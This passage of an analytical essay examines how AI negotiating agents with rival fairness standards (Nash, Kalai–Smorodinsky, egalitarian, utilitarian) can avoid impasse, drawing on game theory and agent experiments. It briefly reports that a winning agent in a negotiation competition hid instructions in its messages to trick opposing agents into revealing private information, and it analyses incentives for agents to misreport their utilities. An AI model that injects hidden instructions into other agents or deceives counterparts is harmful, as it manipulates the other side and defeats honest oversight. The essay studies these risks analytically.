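The agents that could switch standards begin with one welfare function from a list. If the other agent seems to be following a different function on the list, they pick again at random, and they punish only behaviour that fits none of the functions. In the asymmetric concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common. In the coin game, making just one agent flexible raised the score of the bad mismatch from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

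The drawback is that other agents can exploit a flexible one. In the draft, Stastny and colleagues let the agents in the concert game announce which standards they would accept. If the announcements overlap, a random draw picks one of the shared standards. If both agents accept both standards, their average payoffs are (3, 1.5). But the first agent can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by accepting only the utilitarian standard, and the second can raise its own from 1.5 to 2 by accepting only the egalitarian one. If both do this, they get nothing.

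Flexibility is still valuable when both agents try to exploit it. Suppose each can either insist on its preferred standard or accept both. In the mixed equilibrium, each insists a third of the time, so they fail to agree one time in nine and get average payoffs of (2.67, 1.33). If each had to pick a single standard, they would fail to agree five times in nine in the mixed equilibrium and get half as much on average.

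Stastny and colleagues argue that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose A has a utilitarian policy (a complete plan for how to act in every situation) and B an egalitarian one, and that two agents who share either standard would be in equilibrium. A then cannot earn more than 44.4 against B, which is what A earns when both are egalitarian. Otherwise A would gain by switching to the utilitarian policy when both were supposed to be egalitarian, and the egalitarian standard would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, B cannot earn more than 16, its payoff when both are utilitarian. To do better against a partner with a rival standard, at least one of them needs a policy that a partner can take advantage of.

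The mixed equilibrium in the demand game also gave A and B an average of (44.4, 16), the same as this limit. Agents can do much worse if each responds to an unexpected action by punishing the other forever. Both can then end up with no more than they could secure against an opponent trying to hurt them.

### Evidence from language models

Language models should be less likely than these small agents to reach an impasse, because they can explain what they want, change their minds during a conversation and draw on much the same human writing about fairness. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that language models traded cautiously and accepted most offers, while the statistical agents in the same game bargained aggressively and often rejected offers. An agent that accepts most offers will seldom cause an impasse, but a tougher partner can exploit it.

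Pairing different models does not seem harmful in itself. In the resource-sharing game that Yao and colleagues studied, mixed pairs often did better than two copies of the same model when their projects conflicted strongly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini achieved 79.8 per cent of the largest joint reward, compared with 63.7 per cent for two copies of Sonnet and 68.2 per cent for two copies of GPT-5 mini. The advantage shrank when the projects were more compatible. *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games played in ordinary language, found that using the same model on both sides did not affect efficiency or fairness.

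These results don't necessarily contradict those with learning agents, because neither experiment gave the models rival standards of fairness. Two models from different companies may have similar standards, and a model may disagree with a copy of itself if the two have different roles. The evidence therefore counts against the idea that agents fail to agree merely because different companies built them. We can learn little from it about agents whose users or developers have given them incompatible rules.

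An experimenter could test this directly by telling one agent to follow the utilitarian rule and the other the egalitarian rule in the problem of A and B, then exchanging the rules. If the demand game predicts the agents' behaviour well, they should fail to agree more often when each has the rule that favours its own role. With the rules exchanged, they should agree but may leave gains unused. The experimenter would also need pairs with the same rule, to check that the agents can follow their instructions.

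### Ruthless agents

The largest body of evidence on impasse between language-model agents concerns a different cause. In June 2026, the journal PNAS published the results of a competition in which people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. According to MIT Sloan (2026), the agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, some over a single price and others over contracts with several terms. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, an earlier version of the paper, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) explain that every agent could walk away without a deal and ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Differences between the agents therefore came from their instructions.

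One entry, called "The Art of the Deal", told its agent that fairness did not matter and instructed it to use "ruthless tactics". Other agents routinely walked away, so it often failed to reach a deal and struggled to gain much. Vaccaro and colleagues found more generally that agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often. These agents got less from each deal than colder agents did, but in negotiations over several terms, their higher rate of agreement more than made up for this. This trade-off is similar to the one between flexibility and exploitation.

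GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, so the size of these effects may differ in current agents. The competition's results also do not establish how often rival standards cause an impasse, because a ruthless agent has no standard of fairness and will resist any rule that gives the other side a substantial share. Two agents with rival standards, by contrast, both want a fair agreement, and either might accept the other's rule if it had a reason to.

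The two causes can be hard to tell apart during a negotiation. If A demands 80 and offers B only 16, B cannot know from this whether A is a utilitarian or greedy. B could tell if they swapped roles, because a sincere utilitarian would then accept 16. An agent that sees its partner in only one role may mistake a principled demand for an attempt to exploit it, and walk away.

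## Whether AI agents could settle on one standard

Agents that share a rule would avoid most of these failures, but someone has to choose the rule. The obvious objection is that A and B will disagree about this too, because A does best under the utilitarian rule, followed by the Kalai–Smorodinsky, Nash and egalitarian rules, and B ranks them in the opposite order. Choosing among the four rules then amounts to choosing among four points on the same frontier, which is the dispute the rule was meant to settle.

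The objection is strong when both parties already know their roles, but weaker for a developer whose agents will play each role half the time. If everyone used the same rule, these agents would average between 44.4 units (under the egalitarian rule) and 48 (under the utilitarian one). If every agent picked one of the four rules at random, they would average about 25. The developer therefore gains much more from having a common rule than from getting its preferred rule. A company that uses agents only to buy has less reason to compromise, because a rule that favours sellers costs it money every time.

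### Bargaining over the rule

Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, modeled the dispute about rules as a game. Each party names a rule and claims the payoff that this rule gives it. If the claims are incompatible, the procedure deletes every agreement that gives a party more than it claimed. The parties then apply their rules to the remaining agreements, which produces new claims, and the process repeats.

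Suppose A names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B names Nash's.

| Round | A's claim | B's claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 52.2 | 40 |
| 3 | 51.1 | 40 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 40 |
| Limit | 50 | 40 |

The first round of deletions lowers A's best possible payoff from 90 to 54.5 and B's from 60 to 40. A's falls by a larger percentage, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives A less. The point (50, 40) remains available, so Nash's rule still selects it and B's claim does not change. A's claim keeps falling until the two claims are compatible, at the Nash solution.

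No other rule would help A either. As long as A claims at least 50, (50, 40) is not deleted and B still claims 40, which leaves at most 50 for A. If A claims less than 50, it gets less than 50. The same is true for B, so neither party can gain by switching when both have named Nash's rule. When both have named the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, B can gain by switching to Nash's. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* confirms that only one rule is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem under van Damme's procedure.

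In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, however, the parties can name only rules that are efficient, symmetric and scale invariant, and that do not penalise a party when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. Scale invariance excludes the egalitarian rule, which B favours, and the utilitarian rule, which A favours. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) uses a related game in which the parties can name any rule, and the outcome is still Nash's solution, for any number of parties.

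Other changes to the procedure lead to other solutions. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) describes a version that Youngsub Chun proposed in 1988, which replaces Nash's rule with the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, designed a single game that can produce either solution. The parties make claims, which they may be able to revise, or issue an ultimatum. The game leads to the Nash solution if no revisions are possible and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if all revisions are possible.

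Van Damme's procedure can also waste gains. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed this out and proposed a modified version with the same conclusions. For example, if A names Nash's rule and B names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, their claims of 50 and 36.4 are compatible, so the procedure ends immediately, although B could have 40 without reducing A's payoff.

The more basic problem is that the procedure deletes agreements that neither rule has chosen, and Nash's rule, unlike the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, ignores such deletions. A defender of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule thinks that a party's best possible payoff matters, and so has no reason to accept a procedure that removes it. The parties would then have to bargain over the procedure.

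The agents could also look for a compromise between their rules. Marco Gil, Peris Ferrando and Subiza Martínez (1995) propose one in *A mechanism for meta-bargaining problems* for parties with different ideas of a just outcome. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, describe a procedure that improves the disagreement point in steps until it reaches the frontier. One natural way to improve it is to guarantee each party the smaller of the two payoffs proposed for it. If A proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B proposes Nash's, they are guaranteed (50, 36.4). From there, both rules select (52.3, 38.2). However, compromising in this way gives each party a reason to propose a more extreme rule than the one it believes in.

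### Which rule stands out

Agents may not need a procedure if one rule stands out enough to be a focal point. Treutlein thinks Nash's rule could be one for agents that cannot communicate. He argues that a focal rule must be simple and rest on plausible axioms, because other agents looking for such a rule are then likely to find the same one. He describes this as a judgement about psychology that he has not derived from a model.

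Nash's rule is simple, and it has more support from strategic models than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does. Treutlein also finds the Kalai–Smorodinsky axioms for three or more parties contrived. His searches for academic papers returned over ten times as many results for Nash's rule, though he admits this may be partly because Nash is famous and his rule came first. The reason for a rule's fame hardly matters for choosing a focal point. Two language models trained on the same textbooks might both pick Nash's rule just because the textbooks present it first.

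Treutlein's other argument concerns agents with the same goal. Suppose three agents can create one extra unit of value, and two of them want exactly the same thing. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives half a unit to the shared goal and half to the third agent's. Nash's rule gives two thirds to the shared goal, because the product includes that goal's gain twice. Treutlein thinks this is right, since the two agents would have received a third each if their goals had been different. But AI agents are easy to copy. If Nash's rule gives every agent equal weight, a user can raise their share from a half to two thirds by sending two agents to a negotiation instead of one. The parties would therefore also have to agree on who counts as a party.

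Among the rivals, equal gains in money probably has the best case. People in the bargaining experiments often chose equal earnings without knowing any of the theorems, and language models' training data contain many examples of equal splits. Treutlein accepts that splitting gains equally makes sense when the parties have a common currency. He objects that agents with arbitrary goals do not have one, but an agent that buys office supplies usually does. Equal gains in money are also easier to apply when the parties differ only in their attitudes to risk, because neither agent needs to know how cautious the other's user is.

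Whether a norm survives may depend on how a community enforces it. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) finds that the type of enforcement affects which division of a surplus is least costly to sustain when the parties can break the norm and take more. The table applies this idea to 100 dollars shared by a risk-neutral person and a cautious one, whose utility is the square root of the amount received.

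| What happens to someone who breaks the norm | Cheapest norm to sustain | Risk-neutral person's share |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a fixed fine | Equal money | 50 dollars |
| Has a fixed chance of losing everything | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61.8 dollars |
| Has a chance of losing everything that grows in proportion to the extra amount grabbed | Nash | 66.7 dollars |

In the middle row, someone who breaks the norm might as well try to take all 100 dollars. With an even split, it takes a 50 per cent chance of detection to deter the risk-neutral person, but only 29 per cent to deter the cautious one. If the risk-neutral person gets 61.8 dollars, a 38 per cent chance deters them both, and any other division would require a higher chance of detection to deter one of them. An online marketplace that polices its agents could therefore affect which norm lasts, even if its owners have no view about fairness.

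### What agents must share besides the rule

Two agents can use the same rule and still fail to agree, because the rule's recommendation depends on the facts they apply it to. In every row of the table, both agents use the same rule but make incompatible demands.

| Shared rule | What A believes | What B believes | A demands | B demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Lotteries are possible | Lotteries are not possible | 50 | 48 |
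| Kalai–Smorodinsky | A fifth deal, (100, 0), is available | It is not available | 57.1 | 36.4 |
| Nash | A's fallback is 20 | A's fallback is 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Egalitarian | B's units count double | All units count the same | 61.5 | 44.4 |
| Utilitarian | All units count the same | B's units count double | 80 | 48 |

The first two rows are disagreements about the feasible set. Peitler's relative utilitarian rule avoids the first problem, and Nash's rule avoids the second. In general, Nash's rule requires the agents to agree about the frontier only near the solution, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also requires them to agree about each party's best possible payoff. This favours Nash's rule whether or not unchosen agreements matter to fairness.

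The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all require a shared disagreement point. Treutlein regards the choice of this point as an important open question for his agents, who never meet and so have no talks that could break down. The agents might assume that without an agreement everyone would pursue their own goals, or that everyone would carry out threats. The utilitarian rule needs no disagreement point, but like the egalitarian rule it needs a common scale for the agents' utilities.

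Treutlein proves that, when each agent's actions add to the payoffs independently and the frontiers are smooth, agents that act separately waste gains unless they all trade off everyone's payoffs at the same rates. Even using the same rates may not be enough. In one of his examples, the Nash solution gives each of two agents a payoff of 1. They can reach it if both choose actions worth (0.5, 0.5), or if one chooses (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2). But if the first agent chooses (2, −1) and the second chooses (0.5, 0.5), the payoffs are (2.5, −0.5), and the second agent would have done better without a compromise. Agents that can talk to each other can avoid this by agreeing on their actions as well as on the payoffs.

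In practice, agents have to estimate much of this information. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained a system to propose payoffs near the Nash solution. To make a proposal, the system needs the disagreement points but not the frontier. On their measure of efficiency, it scored 99 per cent for artificial problems, where they could calculate the exact solution, and 89 and 54 per cent on two collections of real human negotiations. Two agents relying on such estimates could easily make incompatible demands, even if both had sincerely adopted Nash's rule.

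### False reports and private information

The agents may also have a reason to lie about their utilities. Scale invariance prevents A from gaining by doubling all its reported utilities, but A can still misreport the value of a single deal. If A claims that (40, 48) is worth only 30 to it, A appears to need more compensation for accepting that deal. Nash's rule therefore gives the deal a smaller probability in the lottery, which moves the true payoffs from (50, 40) to (58, 33.6). The same lie would raise A's true payoff from 54.5 to 57.1 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and from 44.4 to 48.8 under the egalitarian rule.

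In 1979, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed that when two people divide a single good under Nash's rule, each does best to claim to be risk neutral, whatever the other person claims. If the cautious person in the 100-dollar example tells this lie, the split changes from 66.7 and 33.3 dollars to 50 dollars each. The lie removes the penalty for caution that many people find unfair, but the rule then no longer responds to the parties' real preferences.

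Joel Sobel showed in 1981 that when two parties dividing several goods both lie, the possible outcomes include the division that a competitive market would produce if they had equal budgets. This holds for a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, so the choice between these two may matter less when agents can lie freely.

Private information can also cause an impasse between parties who agree about fairness. Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value each lie between 0 and 100 dollars, with every amount equally likely. Only the seller knows the cost, and only the buyer knows the value. Both think it fair to split the gain equally. They name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two. If both were honest, this would split every gain equally.

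But the seller can get a better price by overstating the cost, and the buyer by understating the value. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of the cost plus 25 dollars, and the buyer offers two thirds of the value plus 8.33 dollars. A seller with a cost of 40 dollars then asks for 51.67, and a buyer with a value of 60 dollars offers 48.33, so they do not trade, although a sale would have created a gain of 20 dollars. They trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25 dollars, so they miss 44 per cent of the sales that would have benefited both.

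Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other procedure yields a higher expected total gain in this example if both parties are free to stay out and nobody subsidises them. The missed sales would mostly have produced small gains, so the parties still obtain 84 per cent of the possible gain. Agreeing on a standard of fairness cannot recover the rest, because the parties are lying about how much there is to divide.

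AI agents, unlike people, could let a neutral program read their instructions, calculate the agreement and then delete what it has read. This would stop an agent from lying, but a user could still write false values into the instructions. Revealing private information directly to the other agent is also risky. According to the French technology site Clubic, one of the most successful agents in the large negotiation competition won by hiding instructions in its messages that tricked its opponents into disclosing what they knew.

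### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Agents that cannot settle on one standard can still reduce the damage from disagreement. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed that an agent should sometimes accept an offer that falls below its own standard of fairness. It would accept with a probability low enough that the other side could not expect to gain by insisting on the offer.

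Suppose A holds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B offers the Nash solution. A thinks B deserves 36.4, but B asks for 40. If A accepts with probability p, B expects 40p, which is less than 36.4 if p is below 0.91. A therefore accepts just under 91 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent, B averages 36 by insisting, slightly less than the 36.4 it would get by accepting A's standard. A averages 45, compared with nothing if it always refused.

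The table gives the highest probability with which each agent can accept the other's proposal. In practice, the agent would go slightly below it.

| A's standard | B's standard | A accepts B's proposal | B accepts A's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash | 91% | 92% |
| Nash | Egalitarian | 90% | 89% |
| Utilitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | 44% | 68% |
| Utilitarian | Egalitarian | 36% | 56% |

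The agents usually reach an agreement when their standards are similar, and often fail when their standards are far apart. The method also removes the incentive to choose a standard out of self-interest, because B cannot expect more than A thinks B deserves, however extreme B's rule is. An agent that switches to its partner's norm does not have this protection. A does not need to know whether B is principled or greedy, because the same response works against both.

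The method requires A to follow through on its refusals. Once B makes its final offer, A would rather have 50 than nothing, so an agent that reconsiders at this point will always accept. B also has to know A's policy in advance, or the risk of refusal will not influence what B offers. Software can commit to a policy more easily than a person, but it still has to convince the other side that it has done so.

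Repeated offers cause another problem. If A refuses each offer 10 per cent of the time and B repeats a refused offer once, the probability that A accepts one of the two is 99 per cent. B then averages 39.6, and insisting becomes profitable. A should therefore apply the probability once to the whole negotiation, for example by deciding at the start whether it will accept this kind of offer.

### Making failure less costly

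Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied a different approach, for people who delegate a game to representatives. These people may be unable to predict how their representatives will play, or to agree on how they should play. But they may be able to change the representatives' instructions so that, however the game turns out, both people do at least as well as they would have without the change. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

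In the demand game between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, A and B fail to agree 28 per cent of the time, and their average payoffs are 44.4 and 16 respectively. Suppose their users arrange beforehand that, if the agents make incompatible demands, both sides will sign a modest agreement worth 10 to each. The users can do this without agreeing on which rule is fair. The agents bargain as before, but each user now gets 10 instead of nothing in 28 per cent of cases, which raises the averages to 47.3 and 18.8.

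The agents must bargain as if they would still lose everything if they failed to agree. If they took the safety net into account, they would have less to lose from making the higher demand. In the mixed equilibrium, they would then fail 42 per cent of the time, and the averages would fall back to 44.4 and 16, eliminating the whole benefit. Each user also has a reason to secretly tell their agent about the safety net and have it bargain more aggressively, so each side needs a way to check the other's instructions.

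The users also have to choose the safety net. A would prefer one worth (15, 5) and B one worth (5, 15), so they face a smaller version of the original dispute. It should be easier to resolve, because less is at stake and almost any safety net is better for both than none.

### Signs of convergence and divergence

Language models may come to share a standard without anyone arranging it. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues tested this in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) by repeating an experiment on human groups with groups of AI agents. In the original experiment, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of people to agree on a principle for distributing income. The participants did not know which income class they would be in, and the principle they chose determined their payoffs.

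Both the human groups and the AI groups favoured maximising overall income while guaranteeing a minimum to the worst-off, but the AI groups did so much more consistently. However, the agents' judgements depended significantly on which language model they ran on and on the language of their character descriptions.

The agreement among the AI groups is encouraging, but it would not by itself prevent an impasse between A and B. The participants had little reason to disagree because they did not know their future positions, whereas A and B know theirs. The principle also does not set the size of the minimum, so two agents could sincerely endorse it and still disagree about the agreement as much as before. With a minimum of 16, A and B would sign (80, 16), the utilitarian solution. A minimum of 30 leads to (62.5, 30), one of 40 to the Nash solution, and one of 44.4 to the egalitarian solution.

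Deck and colleagues also cite work by Leng, in which language models showed more human-like loss aversion when prompted in Spanish or French than in English or Chinese. If such differences carry over to bargaining, two copies of the same model negotiating across borders could apply different standards because their users speak different languages.

Developers have begun to consider shared norms more deliberately. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported on the company's plans for agents that negotiate for users. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which summarises the report, Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes, and is developing what it calls "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It is also considering how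 often an agent should consult its user, and how an agent can judge another agent's reliability without becoming too suspicious. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

These questions are about how agents should behave, and a lawyer's duties do not determine where on the frontier a settlement should fall. Anthropic has considered one idea that could still help with the problem of commitment, which is to give agents digitally signed documents that confirm the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. With such a document, A could prove that it will refuse some unfair offers or ignore a safety net. The signature would not prove that the user's stated valuations are true.

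It is uncertain how much a norm in an agent's instructions would achieve. In an Anthropic experiment published in September 2026, 201 employees traded books through their agents. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to make sure everyone got a book. Clubic reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher, on a scale that Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* gives as 0 to 1. Using the stronger model, Opus, instead of the cheaper Haiku made a difference of 0.12 points. A norm that binds both sides equally could therefore still leave the user of the weaker model with the worse deal.

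That user might not notice. In Anthropic's earlier marketplace, Project Deal, agents running on Opus sold the same item for $3.64 more on average than agents running on Haiku, yet the two groups of users rated the fairness of their deals at 4.05 and 4.06 out of 7. Users' complaints are therefore unlikely to reveal whether agents are following a norm. The paper on the book experiment suggests that agents may need certification, similar to the licensing exams for human brokers, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

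A norm from one developer also works only if its competitors accept it, since their agents will often be on the other side of the negotiation. In July, France's competition authority called for open standards for commerce between agents, so that no dominant company could write the rules alone.
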